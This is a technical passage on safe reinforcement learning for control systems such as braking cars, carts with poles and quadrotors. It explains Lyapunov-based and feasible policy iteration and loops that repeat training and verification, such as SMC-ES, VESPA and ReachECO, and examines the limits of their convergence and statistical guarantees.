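*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses a looser safety constraint. Each state x has a cost d(x), such as 1 for driving over an obstacle, and the expected total cost of a run must be at most d₀. This setting, called a *constrained Markov decision process*, allows some violations as long as there are few enough on average.

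Their safety term is a Lyapunov function L, which here works like a budget for the remaining cost. It is never negative, equals zero once the run has ended, and is at most d₀ at the start. At every other state, it must satisfy

L(x) ≥ d(x) + E[L(x′)],

where x′ is the next state and E is the average over the possible next states. In words, the budget at x must cover the cost at x plus the expected budget afterwards.

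Any new policy that satisfies this inequality at every state is safe. Applying the inequality again at x′, and then at each later state, shows that the expected total cost of the run is at most L at the start, which is at most d₀.

The simplest choice for L is the current policy's expected remaining cost, but then a new policy could not raise that cost anywhere. Chow and colleagues therefore add any unused part of the budget to L. Suppose the current policy hits 2 obstacles per run on average, the limit is 5, and a run takes 30 steps on average. The 3 unused hits, spread evenly, give an allowance of 0.1 per step. At each state, the new policy's actions may raise the expected budget at the next state by up to 0.1 compared with the old policy's.

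(The exact version of the method instead maximises the sum of the allowances over all states. The solution puts the whole allowance on the state that the current policy visits least. The neural-network versions spread it evenly.)

*Safe policy iteration* repeats the following steps, beginning with a safe policy:

1. Compute L for the current policy.
2. At each state, find the action probabilities with the lowest expected task cost among those that satisfy the inequality.
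3. Make the result the current policy.

The old policy satisfies its own inequality, so step 2 always has a solution. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in the sequence is safe and that the task cost never rises at any state. Their proof that the policies converge also requires *regularisers*, extra terms that give each optimisation a single best solution. Without these terms, the task cost still converges, because it never rises and can't go below zero, but the policy could keep switching between equally good alternatives.

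The limit need not be the best safe policy. Suppose a robot may hit one obstacle per run and passes two shortcuts, each with an obstacle in it. Driving over the first obstacle saves one move, and driving over the second saves ten. A policy that drives over the first and around the second has used up its budget. The update can't make it drive over the second as well, because that would raise the expected number of remaining hits there from 0 to 1, which the inequality forbids. The update is allowed to avoid the first obstacle but doesn't, because that makes the route longer. The policy therefore stays nine moves worse than the best one, which drives over only the second obstacle.

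Chow and colleagues prove that a suitable L permits an optimal policy if the current policy is already close enough to one. For their experiment, which had a cost limit of 5 and at most 200 steps per run, the theorem requires the current action probabilities to be within about 0.006 percentage points of the optimal ones at every state, so it covers only policies that hardly need improving.

In the experiment, a robot had to reach a goal on a 25-by-25 grid in as few moves as possible, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. Chow and colleagues varied the share of squares with obstacles from 0 to 50% and averaged the results over 20 trials. Safe policy iteration stayed within the safety cost limit and performed well at every density. Four other methods, all more conservative, were also safe but barely improved on the starting policy. A Lagrangian method, which adds the safety cost to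 the objective with an adjustable weight, came close to the optimum in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacles increased.

### Expanding the region with each update

*Feasible policy iteration*, the scheme that Yang and colleagues proposed, works with the stricter requirement that the policy never break the constraint. Each update has three parts:

1. *Policy evaluation* computes how much reward the current policy earns from each state.
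2. *Region identification* computes the safety value F, which is 0 inside the policy's feasible region and positive outside it.
3. *Region-wise improvement* changes the policy. Inside the region, it chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward among those that lead back into the region. Outside the region, it ignores reward and chooses the action that makes F as small as possible.

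In the braking example, suppose the scheme starts from gentle braking and the reward is higher for braking less. The first update has to reject coasting at distance 6 and speed 4. It also changes the policy at states outside the region. At distance 2 and speed 4, coasting or braking gently would hit the wall immediately, while hard braking postpones the crash by a step, so the update switches the policy to hard braking. It does the same at distance 0 and speed 2. Together, these changes let the car stop in time from distance 2 and speed 4, so that state joins the region. The second update can then allow coasting at distance 6 and speed 4.

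Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks from one update to the next and that the reward never falls at any state in the old region. They point out that methods with a fixed constraint often have no solution early in training, when the policy is still far from safe. Here, the dependence on the policy that made margins unreliable is useful, because the constraint changes with the policy and the old policy always satisfies it.

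They also prove that F approaches its best possible value geometrically. With a discount factor γ, the largest remaining error after k updates is at most γᵏ times the initial error. When F is the safety value from the earlier gentle-braking example, γ raised to the number of steps before the first violation, this bound also limits how long the region can keep growing. If any policy is safe from a state, then F there is at most γᵏ after k updates, so the current policy avoids a violation for at least k steps. A deterministic system with n states must revisit a state within n steps and then repeats itself. A run that gets through n steps without a violation is therefore safe forever, so the region reaches its maximum after at most n updates.

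The reward gap also shrinks by a factor of γ per update, but this result is weaker than it looks because the gap is measured against the best policy that never leaves the *initial* region. In the braking example, that policy can't coast at distance 6 and speed 4, so the true optimum may earn more. Yang and colleagues reply that one can treat any later policy as the starting point, and the comparison improves as the region grows. In a finite system, the scheme eventually reaches the true optimum, because there are finitely many policies and each update improves safety or reward until neither can improve.

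Whether the intermediate policies are safe depends on where a run starts. If it starts in the initial policy's feasible region, every later policy is safe for it, because the region never loses states. A run that starts outside that region has no such guarantee until the region grows to include its starting state. If the initial policy is random, there may be almost no safe starting states at first.

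### A separate safety policy

*Dual policy iteration* uses a safety policy, which ignores reward, and a task policy, which pursues it. Li, Hu and colleagues designed the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) for systems with disturbances, such as wind or model errors. It requires safety under the worst possible disturbance.

For the car, the safety value is again the smallest distance to the wall during a run, and the safety policy is meant to keep that distance as large as possible under the worst disturbance. A state belongs to the safety policy's *robust invariant set* if some action there, followed by the safety policy, keeps the system safe whatever the disturbance.

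Each round consists of n updates of the safety policy and one update of the task policy. In a safety update, the algorithm evaluates the safety policy and chooses the safest action at every state. In the task update, it considers only actions that are safe if the safety policy takes over afterwards, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward. At states outside the robust invariant set, the task policy copies the safety policy.

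Changing the task policy can't shrink the set, because the set depends only on the safety policy. The safety updates can't shrink it either, because they never lower the safety values. The induction then shows that the task policy is safe throughout the set. This resembles a shield whose backup policy improves over time.

Li and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the safety policy reaches the largest possible robust invariant set and the task policy reaches the highest worst-case reward within it. The theorem does not require many safety updates per round. If the number of safety updates per round, n, is very large, the algorithm finds the whole safe set before it starts optimising the task. According to Li and colleagues, this works well when a table can list every state but less well with neural networks, because the safety value and the task policy then learn from different data.

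Their proof uses a discounted version of the safety value so that the value has a unique solution. The discounted value of a state is (1 − γ)h + γ × min(h, next value), where h is the present distance to the wall and γ is the discount factor. Discounting can mark an unsafe state as safe. Suppose a car is 10 metres from the wall, and its next step takes it 1 metre past the wall, where it stops. With γ = 0.9, its value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, which is positive, so the state is wrongly marked safe. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.89, and the state is correctly marked unsafe. Li and colleagues assume that γ is close enough to 1 for the difference not to matter.

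The exact schemes differ in what they preserve and where they end up:

| Scheme | Safety requirement | What every update preserves | What the policy converges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov-based safe policy iteration | The expected total cost stays within a limit | Safety from the starting state; the task cost never rises | A safe policy, if one adds regularisers, but not necessarily the best |
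| Feasible policy iteration | No violation at any step | The feasible region never shrinks; the reward never falls inside the old region | The best policy with the maximum feasible region |
| Dual policy iteration | No violation at any step, even under the worst disturbance | The safety policy's robust invariant set never shrinks | The task policy with the highest worst-case reward within the largest robust invariant set |

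### What approximation costs

A real car has infinitely many possible distances and speeds, so engineers can't store a separate safety value for each state. They train a neural network to estimate these values from samples, and the induction no longer automatically applies. A single wrong estimate can be enough to cause a crash. For example, if the network wrongly marks distance 1 and speed 4 as safe, a policy that coasts from distance 5 at speed 4 would pass the check. The car would then reach distance 1 too fast to stop in time, even by braking hard.

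The neural-network version of feasible policy iteration counts a state and action as feasible if the estimated safety value of the next state is below 0.1, instead of requiring it to be exactly zero. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, 0.1 corresponds to a violation about 229 steps ahead. An action that leads to a violation after 300 steps can therefore pass this test even if the estimate is perfect. Yang and colleagues justify the threshold by arguing that, in some systems, avoiding violations for a limited number of steps is enough to avoid them forever.

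The update also adds a penalty that grows without limit as the estimated safety value approaches 0.1. Yang and colleagues argue that this keeps every intermediate policy feasible, so the region keeps expanding. Their argument holds if the safety value is exact, but the penalty is computed from an estimate.

They tested the trained policies on four control tasks, using a grid of starting states for each. All the starting states were ones from which some policy could stay safe. The percentages below are the shares of test runs with a violation, averaged over three training runs:

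| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 4.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lagrangian method (SAC) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Lagrangian method (PPO) | 2.8% | 8.7% | 2.9% | 100% |
| Handwritten barrier function | 4.2% | 0% | 8.7% | 31.1% |

SAC and PPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Feasible policy iteration was the only method with no violations on any task, and its rewards were among the highest. But the percentages suggest grids of only 15 to 24 starting states per task, so each zero probably comes from 45 to 72 runs. That is strong evidence against frequent failures, but it can't rule out unsafe states in the learned region. On four harder robot-navigation tasks, violations were close to zero but not zero.

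Li and colleagues tested a neural-network version of dual policy iteration on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker, with five training runs per task. For the cart, the disturbance could be half as strong as the controller's own force. Of the methods compared, only theirs and a simpler variant of it stayed safe under every type of disturbance tested. Two other safe-learning methods stayed safe only without disturbances. The disturbances came from adversary networks trained alongside the main method. A new adversary, trained against the finished policy, might find weaknesses that these networks missed.

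### Learning at four speeds

The exact schemes finish evaluating one policy before they change it. Deep reinforcement learning usually updates the policy and the safety estimate together, so the estimate is always somewhat out of date. Mathematicians can still analyse such a process if its parts learn at very different speeds.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took this approach. Their algorithm learns four things, from fastest to slowest:

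1. The *critics* estimate the future reward V and the future safety cost C of the current policy.
2. The policy learns from the critics' estimates.
3. The *reachability estimate* p approximates the probability of a violation under the safest possible policy.
4. The *Lagrange multiplier* λ sets how heavily the objective penalises safety costs. It grows as long as the policy causes violations at states that look feasible.

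The policy tries to minimise

(1 − p)(−V + λC) + pC.

If p is close to 0, safety looks possible, and the policy pursues reward while λ penalises violations. If p is close to 1, a violation looks unavoidable, and the policy only keeps the cost low. In between, the objective mixes the two. For example, with p = 0.2 and λ = 10, reward has a weight of 0.8 and cost a weight of 8.2.

The policy barely changes in the time the critics need to become accurate, so they are in effect evaluating a fixed policy. Over the much longer period the policy needs to change noticeably, the critics stay accurate and p and λ barely move, so the policy has an almost fixed objective to optimise. The same reasoning applies to p, with λ almost fixed, and finally to λ. A proof can then treat the levels one at a time, with faster levels already settled and slower ones held constant.

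The order matters because p is supposed to describe the safest policy, not the current one. Ganai and colleagues tested this by changing the learning rate of p. When p learned too fast, it followed the current policy's violation probability, so states that a better policy could have kept safe looked infeasible. When p learned too slowly, λ could grow very large before p became accurate, which made it hard to improve the policy's reward. Both changes led to overly cautious behaviour and lower rewards.

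Ganai and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of their objective. A local optimum is a policy that no small change can improve, although a very different policy might be better. The guarantee is only local because the algorithm improves the policy through small steps along the estimated gradient. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, and estimates that change smoothly with the network's parameters.

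The learning speeds separate completely only in the limit. The theorem requires each learning rate to become negligible compared with the next faster one. Each rate's sum over all updates must also be infinite, so that learning doesn't stop too early, and the sum of its squares must be finite, so that random errors die out. For example, if the rates at update k are k^(−0.6), k^(−0.7), k^(−0.8) and k^(−0.9), each is still a quarter of the next faster one after a million updates. Reaching a hundredth would take 10²⁰ updates. Engineers can choose rates that are far apart from the beginning, but the theorem gives no minimum separation for a run of ordinary length.

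On six simulated tasks, the algorithm generally achieved the best balance between reward and safety. On a task with a running robot, it had no violations and the highest reward of the safety-constrained methods. On a task with buttons and moving obstacles, another method earned slightly more reward but caused more than three times as many violations.

### Safety in the limit and safety during training

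As with the margins, a policy can violate safety constraints during training even if it converges to a safe one. Ganai and colleagues list limiting these violations as future work.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019) had earlier proved another result of this kind in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for policies with a limit on expected cost. A neural network's cost usually varies too irregularly with its parameters to optimise directly, so at each update their algorithm replaces the reward and the cost with simple quadratic approximations, built from sampled runs and averaged over past updates. It solves this easier problem and moves the policy part of the way towards the solution.

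The approximate problem sometimes has no solution that meets the cost limit, even if the original problem has one. The algorithm then loosens the limit by as little as possible and continues. It can also start from an unsafe policy. Yu and colleagues prove that the policies converge with probability 1 to a *stationary point*, where no small permitted change improves the objective to a first approximation.

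This procedure does not guarantee that the intermediate policies meet the real limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and changing a parameter by z gives a true cost of 4 + z + z². An approximation with the right value and slope at z = 0 might be 4 + z + 0.1z², which allows z up to about 0.92, where the true cost is about 5.8. Moving only part of the way reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the approximation is not an upper bound on the cost.

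Safe policy iteration, by contrast, guarantees that every later policy is safe if the starting policy is safe and the evaluation is exact. Chow and colleagues also tested neural-network versions that started from a random policy and did not meet these conditions. In these experiments, once training had found a safe policy, all later policies were also safe, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

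If training happens entirely in a simulator, unsafe intermediate policies do no physical harm. But training stops after a finite number of updates, and a theorem about the limit doesn't prove that the resulting policy is safe. Engineers still have to verify that policy before deploying it.

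## Do repeated rounds of training and verification end?

When a trained policy fails verification, engineers usually change it and try again. Many verifiers help by returning a *counterexample*, a state or scenario in which the policy fails. The engineers can then repeat a loop:

1. Train a policy.
2. Verify it, and stop if it passes.
3. Collect the counterexamples.
4. Retrain or repair the policy so that it handles them, and return to step 2.

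Repeating training and verification breaks the circularity because the policy that passes the last check is the one engineers deploy. Every earlier policy has failed a check, so engineers normally run the loop in a simulator or on a mathematical model. The loop may also never produce a policy that passes.

### How one repair can cause the next failure

Suppose a single number b sets how hard a car brakes in an emergency. To stop before a wall on a short road, the car must brake at 6 m/s² or harder. When a truck is close behind, it must brake at 5 m/s² or less, or the truck will hit it. The verifier rejects b = 4 because of the wall, so the engineers retrain and get b = 6. The verifier then rejects 6 because of the truck, so they retrain and get 4 again, and this cycle can repeat forever.

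The cycle ends if the engineers keep every counterexample. Training then has to satisfy both b ≥ 6 and b ≤ 5, which is impossible. The engineers learn from this that they need a policy that brakes differently when a truck is behind.

Even if training keeps every counterexample, the loop can continue forever without repeating a policy. Suppose roads differ in grip, and the most slippery one requires the car to start braking 50 metres from the wall. The current policy starts at 40 metres. The verifier returns a road that requires 45 metres, and retraining moves the braking point to exactly 45. The next counterexample requires 47.5 metres, the one after that 48.75, and so on. Each policy handles all the earlier counterexamples but is still unsafe. The braking points converge to 50 metres, which would be safe, but never reach it.

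A check is *sound* if every policy that passes it has the property being checked. Soundness doesn't guarantee that any policy will pass, so the loop can run forever even with a sound verifier, as it does in this example.

A small change to the repair step makes the loop in the example end. If each repair adds one metre more than the counterexample requires, and the counterexamples again lie halfway between the current braking point and 50 metres, successive repairs move the braking point to 46, 49 and 50.5 metres, and the third repaired policy passes. In general, a loop must end if each repair makes at least a fixed minimum of progress and total progress is limited. It must also end if the number of possible policies is finite and each round permanently rules out at least one. In both cases, the training step has to find a policy that handles all the counterexamples so far, or show that none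 exists.

Training a neural network offers no such assurance. Training can get stuck, and the network can stop handling an old counterexample correctly while learning a new one. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note that retraining changes the policy globally and may introduce new failures. They also cite earlier work by Boetius, Leue and Sutter that says fine-tuning on counterexamples is not guaranteed to terminate.

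### Learning a certificate together with the policy

A search for a certificate can fail without producing a counterexample. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, use a different kind of feedback: how far the search was from succeeding. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and use the data to improve the estimates of the model's unknown parameters.
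2. Hold the policy and the model fixed, and search for a barrier or Lyapunov function. If none satisfies all the conditions, find the smallest amount c by which one would have to loosen them.
3. If c = 0, stop. Otherwise, calculate how c depends on the policy's parameters, and change the policy so as to raise the reward and lower c.

Because the conditions are polynomial, Wang and colleagues can write the search as a standard convex optimisation problem and then differentiate its solution with respect to the policy's parameters.

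For example, the system ẋ = x + u with the policy u = −θx has the candidate Lyapunov function V = x². V changes at the rate 2(1 − θ)x², which must not be positive, so the policy needs θ ≥ 1. For states between −1 and 1 and θ below 1, the smallest upper bound c on this rate is 2(1 − θ). At θ = 0.5, c is 1, and raising θ by 0.1 lowers c by 0.2. Training can therefore use c from a failed search to determine which way to change θ.

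Training maximises the reward minus λc², where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose stronger control uses more energy, so the reward is −θ². The best θ is then 4λ/(1 + 4λ), which is 0.8 for λ = 1 (c = 0.4) and about 0.976 for λ = 10 (c ≈ 0.05). For any finite λ, θ stays below 1 and the state still drifts away from zero, so training settles at a policy for which no certificate exists.

Wang and colleagues prove two convergence results. The first shows that, with suitable step lengths, training approaches a stationary point, though c may not be zero there. The second shows that c converges to zero, but it assumes that λ grows without bound and that every update finds the exact global maximum of the objective. Ordinary gradient training doesn't guarantee finding that maximum.

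If c reaches zero, the certificate is a proof for the identified model. It doesn't cover the real system if the estimated parameters are wrong, although the conditions could include a known bound on their error as a disturbance. V = 0 also satisfies the paper's Lyapunov conditions as written, whatever the policy, so an implementation has to exclude it. The search can also miss a certificate that exists, because some positive polynomials don't have the form that the optimisation problem requires.

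The method found every certificate it searched for on four example systems. A baseline that verified only after training found just one, a stability certificate, and produced an unsafe controller for one of the systems. During training, Wang and colleagues stop a run if the next step could be unsafe. They point out that this checks only one step ahead, so a policy can still reach a state it cannot escape.

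Starting from a safe policy makes it easier to keep training safe. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) start from a policy that is safe but earns little reward, then repeatedly update a model of the dynamics, a barrier certificate and the policy. They report no safety violations during training in simulations with two to four state variables, but their safety argument assumes that the learned model is well calibrated.

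In *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) don't require a safe policy or a valid certificate at the start. They update the certificate in an outer loop around the policy's training and prove that both converge to local optima, though again only in the limit.

### Retraining on failed test runs

Certificates become hard to find for large neural networks and complicated robots. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) therefore runs the loop with random tests in a simulator. The method keeps a set of training scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. It trains the policy with an *evolution strategy*, which changes the network's parameters at random, compares the results, and moves them in the direction that did better.

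The method then draws new scenarios and checks for runs that break a safety constraint or earn less than a promised minimum reward. It adds any such scenarios to the training set and starts training again, this time to improve the worst result instead of the average. If a round finds no failure, the method returns the policy with a statistical guarantee that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε of all scenarios lead to a failure. In the experiments, δ and ε were both 1%.

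Curcio and colleagues don't claim that the loop always ends with a verified policy. For general nonlinear systems, no algorithm can always decide whether a policy that meets all the requirements exists, so the verifier could keep finding counterexamples forever. If its computing budget runs out first, the method stops and returns no policy.

Repeated training and verification produced a policy that passed verification on all 12 simulated robot tasks, with and without added noise. Tasks with a speed limit took fewer verification rounds than those without. Curcio and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of behaviour that fast policies can show. Noise led to more training but fewer verification rounds.

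Only six of 25 published policies from other learning methods passed the safety part of the test, and none of the four for a humanoid robot did. But the loop takes a lot of computation. The humanoid task took about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or roughly 11,000 hours on one, while the ordinary learning methods needed 5 to 20 hours with a single graphics card.

Curcio and colleagues write that their humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state. The test can't establish this, because a policy that falls on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tests without falling. Such a policy also satisfies the 1% limit.

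### How many fresh runs does each round need?

As with 99% coverage for a margin, 299 runs without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. A policy with a higher failure rate would pass all 299 runs with a probability below 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%.

This holds for one test of one policy, but the loop tests a new policy in every round and stops at the first pass. Suppose it produces 20 policies that all fail in slightly more than 1% of runs. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so there is about a 64% chance that one of them passes and the loop returns it.

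As with the margin updates, engineers can prevent this by sharing the 5% among the rounds they plan:

| Planned rounds | Permitted error per round | Fresh runs without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 |
| 5 | 1% | 459 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 597 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 757 |

Going from one round to 20 thus only doubles the length of the test. Even without the longer test, the guarantee weakens only a little, because very unsafe policies hardly ever pass. With 299 runs in each of 20 rounds, engineers can still be 95% confident that the returned policy fails in at most 2% of runs. Rejecting a bad policy also takes few runs, since one that fails in 5% of runs produces its first failure after 20 runs on average.

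If engineers don't know the number of rounds in advance, they can again shrink the permitted error from round to round. If the permitted error in round j is 5%/(j(j + 1)), the test takes 368 runs in the first round and 900 in the 20th.

SMC-ES permits the same 1% error in every round, and its proof applies the guarantee for a single fixed policy to whichever policy the loop returns. After 20 rounds, the total error could reach 18%. The reported policies are probably fine, though, because each passed well over 1,000 consecutive runs without a failure before being accepted. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has only about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, so the total error over 20 such tests would still be below 0.1%.

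All these numbers apply only if the test uses fresh scenarios. Suppose a policy fails in 15 of 299 scenarios, and the engineers retrain it until it passes all 299. It is now certain to pass that test, however often it fails in other scenarios. The calculation with 0.99²⁹⁹ assumes that the choice of policy doesn't depend on the test scenarios, and retraining on them violates this assumption. The other 284 scenarios can't replace fresh ones, even if the engineers leave them out of the training. The old policy already passed them, so they are easier than average for any policy that resembles it.

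Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, follow this rule in Curr-ES, a successor to SMC-ES for physical robots. Curr-ES adds counterexamples to the training set, then restarts verification from scratch with new scenarios. They state that the guarantee applies only to the final policy that passes.

Curr-ES also enlarges the region of starting states. It begins with an ellipsoid for which a simple linear controller is provably safe under a linear model. Once a policy passes there, the method stretches the ellipsoid along one axis and repeats the loop. If it can't find a policy that passes, it goes back to the last policy that did and tries another axis. The process ends when no axis can grow further. Once the first stage has succeeded, there is always an earlier policy to return. But each stage adds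 more tests, and a shared error budget would have to cover them all.

The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for a cart with a pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. The cart has four state variables and the quadrotor has 12, so if these factors refer to volume, both regions grew by about 57% per dimension on average.

The final policies also worked on the physical cart and quadrotor, even in the wind from a large fan. The quadrotor policies from the first stage had passed their statistical test too, but failed to complete the course in a more realistic simulator. A guarantee for one simulator and one set of starting states may not hold for others.

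### Retraining from states that lead to failure

Random tests easily miss rare failures. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 million starting states for a policy that balances a pole on a cart, and only 12 led to a failure within 200 steps. A test with 299 runs would almost certainly accept this policy, which is correct if a failure rate of 1% is acceptable. If no failure is acceptable, the verifier has to cover every starting state.

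VESPA does this for policies in the form of decision trees. A tree compares one state variable at a time with a fixed number, so it divides the state space into boxes with one action each. The verifier starts from the set of all permitted starting states and calculates, for each later step, a set that contains every state the system could reach. These sets are slightly too large, so an unsafe state in one of them may be a false alarm. If they contain no unsafe states, the policy is safe in the model.

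VESPA traces the failure back to earlier regions, by 10 steps in the pole task, because retraining from the point of failure would be useless when it is already too late to act. Half of the new training runs start from these earlier regions. The other half start from ordinary states so that the policy doesn't forget how to handle them.

A retrained policy replaces the current one only if it does at least as well in verification. In the pole task, the verifier must prove the new policy safe for at least as many steps. In the other task, MountainCar, a car must build up speed to leave a valley, and a policy is "safe" if the car gets out within 200 steps. König and colleagues divide the starting positions into 16,384 small intervals, and a new policy must either pass verification completely or succeed from a larger share of the intervals than the current policy.

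This rule prevents the overall result from getting worse, but it doesn't prevent every new failure. A policy that loses 500 intervals and gains 1,000 still counts as an improvement. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the loop ends. The share of successful intervals can rise at most 16,384 times, but any number of rejected policies could come between two improvements. In the pole task, the loop could alternate between two equally good policies. König and colleagues therefore allow at most 11 rounds for the pole and five for the car.

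They compared VESPA with the same loop without counterexamples, which started all its training runs from ordinary states:

| | Before retraining | VESPA | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: average number of steps proven safe, out of 200 | 63.8 | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
| MountainCar: average share of intervals proven | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MountainCar: runs that ended with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

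Using counterexamples reduced the number of rounds needed. In the pole task, VESPA took two rounds to reach a level that the version without counterexamples reached after ten. In the 42 MountainCar comparisons in which both versions ended with a proof, VESPA took 2.2 rounds on average and the other version took 2.7. But most of the improvement in MountainCar came from continued training and repeated checking, since the version without counterexamples did nearly as well.

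No run in the pole task ended with a proof for all 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 VESPA runs, the verifier ran out of memory, so the loop stopped without showing whether the policy was safe. The average reward also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500, possibly because training runs ended at step 200 while the reward counted 500 steps.

### Changing only the actions that cause a failure

Kresse and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. Their method, ReachECO, works with controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and apply one fixed action in each. As in VESPA, the verifier calculates sets that contain all reachable states. When one of these sets could lead to an unsafe state, ReachECO goes through the following steps:

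1. Look for a different action that avoids the danger.
2. If there is none, go back one time step and look for an action after which the system can stay safe for one step longer. Repeat this as often as necessary.
3. Record the safe choices as a constraint on the policy.
4. Choose one action for each cell so that all the recorded constraints hold together, staying close to the original policy.
5. Resume verification from the earliest time step that the change could affect.

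Step 2 is necessary because a failure often has an earlier cause. A car five metres from the wall at 20 m/s has no safe action left, so the repair has to make it brake sooner. Step 4 requires the repair for one failure to satisfy the constraints from the others, which prevents cycles like the one in which the car's braking alternated between 4 and 6. If the constraints conflict, ReachECO searches further back in time for a solution.

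A local patch leaves the actions in all other cells unchanged, but it can change the trajectories. Suppose a robot drives straight into a pillar, and a patch makes it turn left in the cell in front of the pillar. The robot now enters cells that it never reached before and that the earlier verification never covered. The old actions there may steer it into a wall. So a local patch can cause new failures, but only in runs that pass through a patched cell. All other runs stay the same, which ordinary retraining can't guarantee. Step 5 then checks the new trajectories.

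Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always ends, either with a policy that passes or with the answer "unknown". The proof assumes finitely many cells, actions and time steps, and a solver that finds a solution in step 4 whenever one exists. ReachECO may discard some constraints to resolve a conflict, but it never discards those it has traced back to the starting states. The set of states it has identified as hopeless can only grow, and since there are finitely many possibilities, this can't continue forever.

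ReachECO can end without finding a policy that passes. It will find one if it tries every action and some policy on the same cells would pass a check of all its possible paths with the verifier's approximate sets. If it tries only some actions, it may return "unknown" even though a repair exists. The real solver also has a time limit, so the assumption about step 4 can fail.

The proof also doesn't give a useful limit on the running time. In a cruise-control task with a large starting region, ReachECO had to look 11 or more steps ahead. With 11 possible actions per step, there are about 285 billion sequences of 11 actions, too many to search. Kresse and colleagues instead allowed only full braking as a repair, which is enough for this task, and ReachECO then took 19 seconds on average.

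The four systems from 2026 differ in what they check and in how the loop can end:

| System | Check | Repair | Guarantee after a pass | How the loop can end without a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMC-ES | Random runs | Retrain a neural network on failed scenarios | At most 1% of scenarios fail, with a stated confidence | The computing budget runs out |
| Curr-ES | Random runs from a growing region | Retrain on failed scenarios | The same, for starting states in the final region | Training reaches its limit; the last policy that passed remains available |
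| VESPA | All reachable states of a decision tree | Retrain from regions that lead to failure | The policy meets the requirement from every starting state, for a fixed number of steps | The rounds or the memory run out |
| ReachECO | All reachable states of a controller with fixed cells | Change the actions in individual cells | No failure from any starting state, for a fixed number of steps or forever | The answer is "unknown" |

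ReachECO repaired all five cruise controllers in the experiments and proved them safe for unlimited time. In a spacecraft-docking task, it certified all three controllers it started with. One needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells. The third had been safe in only 76% of test runs, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its more than 330 million cells. The repairs took between 15 and 65 minutes.

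In a third task, a car had to drive around two obstacles. The original policy had no failures in 1,000 random runs, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third time step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the policy then passed verification. The car almost never visited some of these cells in the random runs. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the repair removed a rare failure or only a false alarm.

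A loop without a proof of termination can still end in practice. For the cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues also built two loops that fine-tuned the policy on counterexamples, using prior knowledge of which states make a crash unavoidable. Both produced policies that passed, the first after an average of 25 seconds and the second after 29 minutes. Using the same knowledge, ReachECO took two seconds. By their measure, it changed 8% of the policy, while the first loop changed 97% and the second 48%. Another fine-tuning method, which used only the requirement that the car not crash, trained for 200,000 further steps, and none of its policies was safe in every test run.
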